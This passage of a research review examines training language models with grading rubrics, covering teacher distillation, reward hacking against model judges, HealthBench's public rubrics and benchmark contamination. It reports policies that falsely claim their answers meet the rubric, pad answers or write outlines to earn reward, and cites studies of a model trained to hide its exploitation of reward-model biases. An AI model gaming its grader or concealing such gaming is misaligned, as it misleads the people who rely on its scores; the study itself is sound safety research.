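So false claims increased even when the model was not trained to satisfy a judge. GPT-5.4 checked the claims without searching for sources, so the absolute numbers may be inaccurate. The comparison also uses the weak training judge, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

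The appropriateness scores in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* follow the same order, with the teacher-trained policy between the untrained model and the reward-trained one, though the teacher-trained policy's answers also had a tighter length limit. Some of the growth in answer length may come from the wording of the teacher's prompt. Rezaei and colleagues' template asks for a "thorough response," and a teacher that follows this instruction will favor longer answers whatever the rubric contains.

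### What the policy picks up from its teacher

The same template ends with an instruction to "address the criteria naturally without explicitly referencing them." To test this, Rezaei and colleagues had two Qwen3 reasoning models write 4,000 medical answers each from the teacher's prompt. The private reasoning still mentioned the rubric in 70 percent of cases for one model and 73 percent for the other, compared with fewer than 1 percent when the prompt had no rubric. One model, asked about a rare form of muscle weakness, worked through 30 criteria by number.

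If the policy learned to match the teacher's reasoning about the rubric, it would refer to criteria it had never seen. Rezaei and colleagues therefore compute the loss only on the final answer, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

*OPD Before RL* shows how much damage such habits can do when a policy is then trained on a rubric reward. Its teacher is a larger model that sees the rubric, with 32 billion parameters for the Qwen policies. One group of policies was fine-tuned on the teacher's finished answers. Another group wrote their own answers and learned to match the teacher's word probabilities. Both groups then trained on this reward with GRPO. A keyword search counted the science answers that mentioned the rubric or contained claims that they were correct, and the judge regraded those answers with an instruction to ignore such claims.

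| What the policy did before the rubric reward | Answers that vouch for themselves | Average score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's finished answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, a policy from the first group claimed that it had given the full derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A policy from the second group wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

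Both groups learned from a teacher that could see the rubric, so the teacher's access to it can't by itself explain the difference. *OPD Before RL* suggests that the teacher, which was told to maximize its score, put some claims of compliance into its finished answers. The policy copied them, and the reward then made them common. This fits the exploration bottleneck, because the copied claims gave the reward something to strengthen.

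Softer instructions didn't solve the problem. When the teacher was told simply to write a complete answer, the policies that copied it learned to game the reward in a different way, by writing outlines of what a good answer should discuss. By step 896, a search for these outlines flagged 42.6 percent of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The 1.7 percent needs some care because only flagged answers went back to the judge. A policy that gamed the rubric without using the listed phrases would have kept its score. When GPT-4o-mini regraded every answer on separate test questions, the policies that had matched probabilities still scored higher, but by a smaller margin. On science, the scores were 0.735 to 0.682 for the smaller Qwen policy and 0.829 to 0.815 for the larger one.

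*OPD Before RL* also compares training with the teacher alone to training with the rubric reward alone. The judge that supplied the training rewards scored the reward-only policies higher on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, which was told not to give credit for mere claims, scored the teacher-only policies higher on RubricHub's science questions (0.705 to 0.651 for the larger policy). The training judge's leniency may explain part of the reward's lead on those questions, but the two graders are different models with different instructions, so other explanations are possible.

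### How much of the rubric has the policy absorbed?

A rubric in the prompt can also be used to tell when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues developed such a measure, the self-internalization gap, to avoid paying for three frontier models to grade every checkpoint.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its system prompt. The same policy then scores how likely those answers are with the rubric and without it:

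$$\Delta = \text{average over answers of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per word. If a typical answer has $\ell = -0.5$ with the rubric and $-0.9$ without it, the gap is $-0.4$, so each word is on average about two thirds as likely under the policy without the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric no longer changes what the policy writes.

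In all four of their main runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When the training judge was weak, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, around when the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's best reward, while stopping when the training judge's reward peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 percent.

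The gap could also shrink if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs, where the panel's reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine throughout training. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stalled.

The gap does not reveal what the rubric omits. The panel's reward is a rubric score, so the correlation shows only that the gap tracks how well answers meet the criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, yet rubric-free judges mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

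This matters for teacher-only training because its loss is closely related to the gap between writing with and without the rubric. Training the policy with a teacher that sees the rubric can shrink this gap directly, so the gap is no longer much of an independent check on the policy.

### What the policy cannot infer

When a teacher uses information that the policy can't observe, the policy can only learn to imitate the teacher's average behavior across cases that look the same to the policy. Researchers who study imitation call the resulting shortfall the imitation gap.

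Suppose two physicians write rubrics for nearly identical messages about ear pain. One wants a list of causes and the other wants a short reply. The teacher starts a list with probability 0.9 given the first rubric and 0.01 given the second. The policy cannot tell the messages apart. With forward KL, its best option is the plain average of the two, so it starts a list 46 percent of the time. With reverse KL, its best option is the normalized geometric average, which is 23 percent, so under either objective neither physician reliably gets what they asked for.

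A mixture of styles does little harm, but the problem is worse when the rubric contains facts. One RubricHub prompt asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes, and a criterion with the top weight of 10 requires the answer to state that it is beriberi, which gives the teacher the solution. Bablani and colleagues describe a rubric as soft information, which steers an answer without dictating it, unlike the solution to a mathematics problem. That description fits a criterion such as "advise the patient to find a mental health provider," but not the beriberi criterion.

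Most models have learned about beriberi. With a more obscure fact, the policy would be trained on a teacher's confident, specific claim, and might learn to make such claims without learning the facts behind them. On new questions, it would then state guesses with the same confidence. This would help explain why false claims rose in the audit by Rezaei and colleagues, but they didn't test it.

The policy falls well short of its teacher. Reading the rubric raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 33 to 78 on RubricHub's medical prompts. Averaged over four models, training recovered only about 20 percent of the gain from reading the rubric in medicine and 11 percent in science. These shares are rough, because Rezaei and colleagues measured the gain from reading the rubric with a more lenient judge and on different prompts. Policies in *OPD Before RL* also levelled off far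 below their teacher. The imitation gap is one possible cause. Small policies may also be unable to do what a larger teacher does, and a few hundred training steps may be too few.

One remedy is to give the teacher only what the policy could in principle work out from the question. Gu and colleagues first train a model to write a rubric from the question alone, then give that rubric to the teacher in the main stage of training. They did this to avoid the cost of expert rubrics, and didn't measure whether it narrows the imitation gap.

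Robert and Qader similarly object that if the privileged information is too informative, the policy memorizes shortcuts that won't be available in use. They also warn that word-by-word supervision can narrow the range of reasoning a model produces, which they call collapse. Their review covers only mathematics and reports no new experiments, so it doesn't settle how far either problem extends to rubrics. *OPD Before RL* offers some reassurance about collapse. It found more varied word choices in policies that matched a teacher's probabilities than in policies that copied its answers.

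Robert and Qader recommend a control in which the teacher reads random or irrelevant information. Neither Bablani's team nor Rezaei's ran one, so some of the gains might come from having any extra text in the teacher's prompt. That effect is probably small, since a reference answer in the same place helped far less on HealthBench.

### Does removing the judge remove the pressure to game?

Showing the rubric only to a teacher model removes the pressure to exploit the judge, since the policy learns to match the teacher and has no score to inflate. Bablani and colleagues had to strongly penalize their GRPO policy for moving away from the original model, because without the penalty it gamed the judge and ended up producing degenerate, non-English text. A teacher would give such text a low probability, and the policy would move away from it.

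Using a teacher also limits how far training can push the policy. Under a reward, the policy can keep gaining by adding paragraphs as long as each one earns another point, but a policy trained to match a teacher has nothing left to gain once it does. This limit holds best when the teacher's weights are fixed, as in the experiments of Rezaei and colleagues. In one version of Bablani's method, the teacher moves 2 percent of the way towards the policy after every step, so after about 35 steps, half of the teacher comes from recent versions of the policy. The teacher could then pick up the policy's bad habits.

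There is no such protection against gaming that exploits the rubric's omissions, because a teacher that reads the rubric can go wrong in all the ways a policy reading it could. If the rubric lists eight of 20 equally useful points, a teacher that writes only for the list will push the policy away from the other 12. The push is weaker than if the policy saw the list itself, since the policy can't know which eight points a new question's rubric contains. The policy most readily picks up what the teacher does on every prompt, such as adding disclaimers. A hidden rubric teaches the same general habits through the reward.

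Bablani and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete or biased rubric can pass on its omissions. The lists they give the teacher also leave out the weights, so nothing marks an essential warning as more important than a minor courtesy. Their teachers read physicians' rubrics, while RubricHub's rubrics come from language models and reward responses almost exclusively for what they include, which may partly explain why false claims rose in the other study.

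A trainer could find out before training how much gaming a teacher would pass on. The untrained model would answer a few hundred prompts with the rubric in view and again without it, and judges who hadn't seen the rubric would compare the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 0.75 against the rubric in medicine when it had the rubric in view, about twice what any of their weak-judge training achieved without it. If the judges also preferred the answers written with the rubric, the teacher would be worth copying, but if they preferred the others, training would make the policy worse as its rubric score rose.

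## What happens when the rubric is published for everyone?

Publishing a rubric lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets developers train on it, which makes a high score weaker evidence of good answers. No experiment seems to have measured how much publication itself increases gaming. HealthBench is the best case to study, because researchers have both trained on its public rubrics and searched them for errors.

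### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark for health AI systems, in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the company built it with 262 physicians practicing in 60 countries, with the stated aim of helping researchers measure the benefits of AI systems in health care. A language model wrote most of the conversations from material that physicians had listed (*Medmarks*, 2026). The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese.

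Some criteria recur, above all the physicians' 34 consensus criteria. At least one of them applies to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations.

OpenAI also published the judge's instructions and named the judge, GPT-4.1. To test it, OpenAI collected and released 60,896 physician verdicts on whether particular answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that usually two physicians judged each answer against a criterion, and that they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the judge did at least as well as the average physician in five of the seven health themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

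So the judge is roughly as reliable as one more physician. But the test covered only the consensus criteria, and it didn't measure how well the judge would grade answers from a policy trained against it.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released it alongside a free chatbot for clinicians and claimed that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the new benchmark adjusts scores for response length, which should reduce the gain from padding.

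### How a published rubric reaches a model

The most direct way to use a published rubric is to train on it. Bablani's and Zhou's teams both trained on part of HealthBench and tested on the rest. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) did the same, holding out 1,000 especially difficult conversations for the test. Because the judge is public too, a developer can train against the same judge that grades the final test. The policy can then learn where the judge is lenient and what the rubric omits, and the test won't reveal either.

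Mahmoud and colleagues could use HealthBench to detect reward gaming because they trained on other rubrics with a different judge. Their weak-judge policy's HealthBench score peaked and then fell while its training reward kept rising. If they had trained on HealthBench with its own judge, the two scores would probably have risen together for longer.

A developer can also tune a product to the rubric without training the model. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-agent pipeline built for HealthBench Professional. Anyone who can read the criteria can keep adjusting prompts and processing steps until the score rises.

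Other developers write similar rubrics or use public collections such as RubricHub, and the effect depends on how they use them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, RubricHub did much less damage as a set of examples than as a reward. A 4-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate the collection's published answers improved from 54.1 to 66.3 on HealthBench's consensus criteria, though it fell from 65.2 to 59.5 on the MedQA exam. Using rubrics from the same collection as a reward lowered the HealthBench score to 26.0.

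Rubrics can also enter a model's pretraining data by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96 percent of the test problems in HumanEval and 85 percent of those in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When prompted with a few test examples, some base models wrote out others with their answers. Nobody seems to have run this check on HealthBench's rubrics, which are newer and longer.

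Keeping the original files out of the training data wouldn't be enough. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web-scale text collections for benchmark questions and traced some of the leaks to blogs and papers that quoted a question as an example. HealthBench can leak the same way, since Bablani and colleagues print two of the ear-pain criteria in their paper. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that removing exact copies leaves paraphrases and discussions behind. A paraphrased rubric is nearly as useful as the original, because a policy can learn to ask about the drops without seeing the criterion's exact wording.

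A model that remembers the rubric for a particular conversation is in much the same position as one that reads it in the prompt, except that the trainer may not know the model has the rubric.

### Why holding back conversations doesn't hide the criteria

Researchers who train on part of HealthBench keep the test conversations out of the training set, but a criterion that applies to many conversations will usually appear in both sets. Suppose a criterion applies to $m$ conversations, and a share $p$ of all conversations goes into training at random. If one of the $m$ conversations lands in the test set, the chance that training contains none of the others is about

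$$(1-p)^{m-1}$$

When half the conversations are in training, a random split has a 50 percent chance of hiding a criterion that applies to two conversations. The chance falls to about 6 percent for a criterion that applies to five and about 1 in 500,000 for one that applies to 20. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria cover 3,671 conversations, so each applies to at least 108 on average, and an ordinary random split would not hide a typical one.

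Zheng and colleagues counted how often criteria recur in their benchmark, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. About 42 percent of the criteria belong to a single case, and about 40 percent appear in more than 20 cases. A random half of such a benchmark would therefore share at least two fifths of its criteria with the other half. HealthBench's share may differ, because its physicians wrote rubrics of varying length and drew on a shorter shared list.

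Criteria that never repeat word for word can still follow a template. "Explains possible causes of mild ear pain" and "explains possible causes of a stiff neck" are different criteria, but a model that habitually explains possible causes can satisfy both. *InfiMed-ORBIT* checked for overlap between its training and test sets and found very few near-duplicates when it compared prompts and rubrics together. Because the rubrics share templates, it interprets its results as showing that the policy can handle new prompts within a familiar rubric framework, not new kinds of rubric.

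Learning a recurring criterion isn't necessarily gaming. If every good answer about chest pain should make the emergency referral clear, a policy that learns to do so has learned good medicine, even if the criterion was public. This is like Case B, where the listed points are the ones that matter. Criteria written for one conversation are more like Case A, because they are only a sample of what a good answer might contain. Training on the public half can then raise the score on the other half by teaching the policy what this group of physicians tends to write down.

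To find out which has happened, researchers can split by criterion instead of by conversation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came close to this by keeping the physicians' consensus criteria for testing. Scores on the ordinary HealthBench criteria alone would have shown an improvement.

### Can a model learn to game by reading about its grader?

A public rubric describes how models are graded, and there is some evidence that training on such descriptions can change a model's behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents.

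The biases were fictional, so the model couldn't have learned them from ordinary text. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tested methods of detecting hidden behavior on a Llama 3.3 70B version of the model, reports that Anthropic also trained the model never to admit to the exploitation when asked. The result shows that a model can act on a description of a grader without being rewarded for that particular behavior. But this model had been rewarded for exploiting other biases, so the experiment doesn't show what reading the description alone would do.

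*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested more directly how reading about gaming affects a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about a fictional world, one in which Claude often games its rewards and one in which it never does. Neither set contained an example of gaming. Hu and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks that encouraged gaming. One task was to describe an artwork using as many terms as possible from a list. An answer counted as gaming if it recycled the terms without adding any insight, much as a policy might name checklist items without discussing them.

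| Model | Measure | Before | After reading that Claude games rewards | After reading that Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | gaming | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest in the series | reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | gaming | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The effect wasn't universal. One of the other models didn't game more after reading about gaming, and the smallest didn't game less after reading the opposite. The effect also shrank a great deal after realistic assistant training, which reduced attempts to tamper with tests to about zero, although small differences in milder gaming often remained. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

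One of their additional experiments is more worrying for rubric training. It began with models that had been trained on the documents and then as helpful assistants, and that showed very little reward-seeking. When these models were later trained in a simple environment that rewarded gaming, those whose documents said that Claude games rewards became much more reward-seeking than the rest. Such documents may therefore leave a tendency that appears only when training rewards it.

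Documents don't reliably have the effect their writers intend, though. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They hoped the documents would protect the model as an inoculation prompt does, but the documents did not prevent the broader misalignment that came with learning to cheat.

These experiments used far more text than one benchmark provides. If a criterion averages 40 tokens (the word fragments that models process), HealthBench's criteria total about 2 million tokens, while the smaller of Hu and colleagues' two document sets had 92 million. A rubric also lists what a good answer contains without suggesting that models should exploit the list. So reading HealthBench probably doesn't make a model much more likely to game rewards in general.

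Publishing a rubric could still make particular kinds of gaming easier to find. Because of the exploration bottleneck, training can't reinforce a habit that the policy never produces. But a model that has read thousands of medical rubrics may already tend to add disclaimers and lists of warning signs, so the reward can reinforce those habits from the first training step. Papers that catalog the mistakes of model judges may be a greater risk than rubrics because they are closer to the documents that Marks and colleagues used.

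### What outsiders found in the open rubrics

The strongest argument for publishing the rubrics is that researchers outside OpenAI can examine and criticize them. *GAPS* (2025), for example, objects that HealthBench's physicians didn't have to explain why one criterion mattered more than another or link it to published evidence.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that medical AI relies too heavily on human opinion and clinical guidelines, and should learn from what happened to patients after treatment. On that view, linking every criterion to a guideline wouldn't be enough.

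*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for eight kinds of flaw in HealthBench Professional's rubrics. For 89 percent of the conversations, a majority of the models agreed that the rubric lacked a criterion the prompt implied, the sort of omission a policy can exploit. This figure is rough because the models often disagreed about which items were flawed, and no physician checked their verdicts.

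The effect of one flaw is easier to measure. Many criteria ask for "at least one of the following" and award all their points for any single item. If such a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning infection, earwax or swimmer's ear, an answer that names only earwax gets all 6. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items, which would be worth 2 points each in this example, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit.

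Splitting all the bundled criteria did not change the ranking of six models under either of two judges. Bundling therefore matters little for comparing finished models, but it could matter more in training, where a policy can earn reward by finding the easiest item on every list. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that a physician may have meant what the criterion asked for. If any one of three pieces of advice is enough for the patient, splitting the criterion would reward padding.

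Publishing the rubric also gives outsiders some protection against a conflict of interest. *MDIA* warns that problems can arise when the company that issues a benchmark also sells models, as OpenAI does. Dixit and Hosseini could regrade the answers with judges from other companies because OpenAI had released the criteria. With a private rubric, they would have had to trust OpenAI's scores.

### Do the scores agree with clinicians?

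The 2026 evidence doesn't show how well HealthBench scores predict which answers clinicians would prefer. The physicians' verdicts show that the judge applies the consensus criteria about as well as a physician does, but they don't show that meeting more criteria makes an answer better.

Physicians scored lower than language models on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which is a warning sign. Physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored the answers against the rubrics. The physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 percent. Eleven frontier language models met between 40 and 52 percent on the full benchmark, with a strict model as the judge. OpenAI similarly reported that models outperformed experts at writing answers to HealthBench conversations.

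The models may really give better answers. But physicians who know a case well may leave out points they consider obvious or unimportant, and a checklist gives no credit for that judgment. The comparison also used different graders and case selections for the two groups. Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average as a reference point for coverage, not as a threshold for safe care.

*MedArena* (2026) let clinicians submit their own questions and choose between two models' answers without a rubric. In 1,571 choices among 12 models, the clinicians cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy. The ranking of the models stayed stable after correction for length and formatting. These results are some evidence against the idea that detailed answers win only because they look thorough, but the clinicians were judging models in ordinary use, not models trained to extremes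 on a rubric reward. The next step would be to compare such a ranking with the same models' HealthBench scores before and after rubric training.

Model judges are faster than clinicians, but their results are less conclusive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies whether model judges favor their own medical answers. Its blinded physician review is still incomplete, so its rankings show only how automated judges compare the answers. The same concern applies to HealthBench when GPT-4.1 grades other OpenAI models.

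Even a perfect comparison with clinicians would be limited because clinicians don't always agree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, for example when a user mentioned ear drops without naming them. Genuine medical uncertainty didn't raise the odds. Clearer conversations might therefore make the benchmark more reliable, whether or not its rubrics are public.

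### Would a private rubric be a better test?

A benchmark can keep its criteria away from developers in several ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists private test sets, encrypted files with licenses that forbid redistribution, and canary strings, unique character sequences that developers can search for when filtering training data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for judging medical benchmarks, gives full marks for measures like these.

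Canary strings and encryption mainly prevent developers from training on a published rubric by accident. A canary string doesn't stop a developer from doing so deliberately, and it disappears when someone quotes a criterion in a paper. Encryption works only until somebody posts the decrypted text.

Another option is to keep replacing the test. LiveMedBench, a medical benchmark with 2,756 cases, aims to avoid contamination. In their audit, Dixit and Hosseini still found bundled criteria in about a quarter of its rubric items, although splitting them changed scores much less than on HealthBench Professional. *Benchmark Contamination* argues more generally that new questions are harder to memorize but aren't necessarily good measures of what the benchmark is supposed to test. It also warns that an agent with internet access could find a new test the day it is published.

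A rubric that defines good medical advice should be public, because physicians need to challenge it and developers need to know what to aim for. But when the rubric is used to measure whether a trained model has improved, it works better if the model's developer hasn't seen it. One body could serve both purposes by publishing the general standards with some worked examples and keeping a set of new conversations and their specific criteria private.

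The private set would then serve the same purpose as the second test in the school studies. Suppose a model's score rises after training by 15 points on the public rubrics and by 9 on the private ones. At least some of the 6-point difference is probably specific to the public rubrics. But the 9 points wouldn't all be real improvement. If the same physicians wrote both sets, the private rubrics would share the public ones' templates, common criteria and omissions, so a model that had learned to add disclaimers would gain on both. To detect such gains, the private set would need some criteria of a different kind, and clinicians would need to compare the answers without any rubric.

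## Which parts of a rubric should the policy see?

A trainer can show the policy only part of a rubric. If nobody could work out a requirement from the user's message, the trainer should add it to the message. For the other criteria, the trainer can reveal the general aims, part of the list, the list without its weights, or only the faults to avoid. Most of the evidence on these options is indirect. The best-tested idea, dropping criteria at random, changes what earns reward rather than what the policy sees.

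### Requirements that nobody could guess

SWE-bench gives coding agents a written description and grades their work with hidden tests, and it shows what can go wrong with secret grading. Engineers had already screened the 500 problems in one subset, SWE-bench Verified, for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them.

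| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| The tests check extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The hidden tests required something unstated in 75 of the 82 faulty problems (about 91%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed.

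One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests check three bugs that the original developers fixed together, but the description covers only one of them.

Unguessable requirements also favor models that have already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of roughly when the software's developers had added it.

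OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Excluding tasks with tests so loose that incomplete solutions passed leaves about 170 by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. In most of these, the tests required something that the description left out or contradicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two.

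Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, gives a rule for avoiding this: "Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description." In the benchmark Terminal-Bench, for example, some tasks had agents write a script without telling them where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one specific place. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed ambiguous instructions and overly rigid grading, and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools.

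A mismatch between the instructions and the grading would do more damage in training than in a test. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. This makes test scores misleading, and in training GRPO would reinforce ignoring the instructions.

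### Which criteria could an expert infer?

Not everything unstated is unfair. OpenAI separated ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying nearby code from requirements that it couldn't reasonably infer. A medical rubric can be sorted in the same way. Yang and colleagues reproduce one from RubricHub, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. These are some of its 16 criteria:

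| An expert could infer it from the question | Nobody could |
|---|---|
| The injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | The answer has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" |
| It peaks between ages 2 and 3 | The exact phrase "ligament laxity" appears |
| The answer is brief and direct | Two medical names for the injury each appear at least twice |

At least five of the 16 belong in the right-hand column.

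The trainer has to decide whether to state or delete criteria like these. If another program needs to find a script in a certain place, the request should state the location. No parent benefits from a section titled "Upper Age Limit," so the trainer should delete that criterion. If it stays and the policy can read the rubric, the policy will add the heading and score higher without helping anyone.

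Methods that show a policy the criteria it keeps missing, such as RISE-RL, are especially prone to this problem. If a rubric requires an arbitrary heading, the policy's answers will probably all omit it, so the method could easily show the policy that criterion. RISE-RL's training data come from the same collection as the nursemaid's elbow rubric.

Trainers can look for these criteria before training. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a frontier model never passes it in many attempts. The same check works for a single criterion. If strong models never meet it without the rubric, an expert can look at the request and judge whether the criterion is difficult or arbitrary. Showing the policy a difficult criterion may help.

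### Stating the aims and hiding the checks

For criteria that an expert could infer, the trainer can describe the general aim and keep the exact test private. For example, as suggested earlier, the trainer could hint that an answer about ear pain should deal with the drops.

SWE-bench already works this way, and its audits show that the main difficulty is writing a description that implies everything the tests check, because writers who know the answer are bad at noticing what they have left out. Hiding the tests also lowered honest performance in *ImpossibleBench*. Neither result comes from rubric training, so the case for this arrangement is an inference.

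The aims also need to be specific enough to guide the policy. "Be safe and helpful" is too vague, but "find out what the drops are before advising on them" reveals the criterion. General standards that apply to many prompts, such as HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, might be a good level of detail, because a policy learns recurring criteria from the reward anyway and stating them reveals little.

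### Showing some criteria and rewarding all of them

A trainer could also change the policy's incentives by showing it a random part of the rubric and scoring its answers on all of it. In the earlier example, an answer has room for ten of the 20 relevant points, and the rubric lists eight. If the policy sees four of those eight, covers them and picks six of the other 16 points at random, it will cover 1.5 of the four hidden rubric points on average.

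| What the policy sees | Score if it fills the space | Score if it stops at the points it saw | Chance that another relevant point earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the list | 50% | – | 40% |
| Four of the eight | 69% | 50% | 25% |
| All eight | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A policy that sees the whole rubric gains nothing by covering points that aren't on it. If it sees only half, it can gain by covering more than the points it was shown, because each further point has a one in four chance of earning credit. This helps the reader when the rubric is only a sample of what matters (Case A), but it encourages padding when points outside the rubric are worthless (Case B) or when nothing limits the length of the answer.

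The trainer can also use the hidden half of the rubric as a warning sign of gaming, with no extra grading, since the judge scores those criteria anyway. If the policy meets more of the shown criteria and fewer of the hidden ones, it is probably tailoring its answers to the criteria it can see.

The trainer would have to choose the hidden half of the criteria once for each prompt and keep it fixed. With a fresh random half on each of five passes through the data, the policy would see, on average, 31 of every 32 criteria at least once. The policy should also see the same criteria for every answer in a group, because Hou and colleagues got worse results when they mixed guided and unguided answers in one group.

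RuscaRL and RISE-RL also show the policy only some of the criteria they reward, but they show these only temporarily, so their results don't establish whether permanently hiding half of the criteria would limit gaming.

### Leaving out the weights

A policy that knows the weights can drop the least valuable criteria when space is short. That is useful if the weights are right, but they often may not be. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the weights in expert-written rubrics for office and computer tasks with the votes of a five-member panel on which criteria were essential. For each criterion they calculated

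$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n$ of the $N$ panelists call it essential. A criterion with four votes out of five scores 0.6, and one with a single vote scores −0.6. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with the higher weights tended to be those that the panel considered less essential.

The panelists were not people, though. GPT-5.5 played all five, so some of these rubrics may have been right and the model wrong.

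Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for explaining the causes of ear pain and 1 for asking about the drops, although asking matters more. A policy that can read the weights will sacrifice the question first, while one that sees only the criteria has no reason to prefer either, at least until it learns from the reward which kind of criterion earns more points. If the weights are right, hiding them makes the policy more likely to leave out something essential.

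Zhou's and Bablani's teams both left the weights out of the prompts that contained criteria, so their results don't show how seeing the weights would have affected their models. Ederer and colleagues' theoretical argument for secret weights depends on the agent being risk-averse, which GRPO is not. Hiding the weights is therefore mainly a precaution against bad weights, and correcting them would be better because the reward uses them whether or not the policy sees them.

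### Showing only what to avoid

Showing the policy only the faults would address the padding problem most directly. The policy learns what to add from criteria that reward including specific content, but not from a list of faults such as recommending unidentified drops or burying emergency advice.

But a policy can avoid every fault by saying almost nothing, so the reward would still need presence criteria, which the policy wouldn't see. Anthropic similarly warns that if a test only checks whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Its own tests therefore also include questions that need no search.

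This arrangement would need a capable judge, because one sentence can show that an answer mentions swimmer's ear, but the judge must examine the whole answer to check that it makes no false claims. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method, RIFL, which adds a fixed set of penalties for known faults to the reward, and note that somebody has to write those penalties. RIFL changes the reward and not the prompt, so it only indirectly supports showing a policy its possible faults.

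### Dropping criteria from the reward at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria count toward the reward and leaves the policy's prompt unchanged. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with the rubric hidden. At each training step, the algorithm removes a new random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers in a group, so their scores are comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

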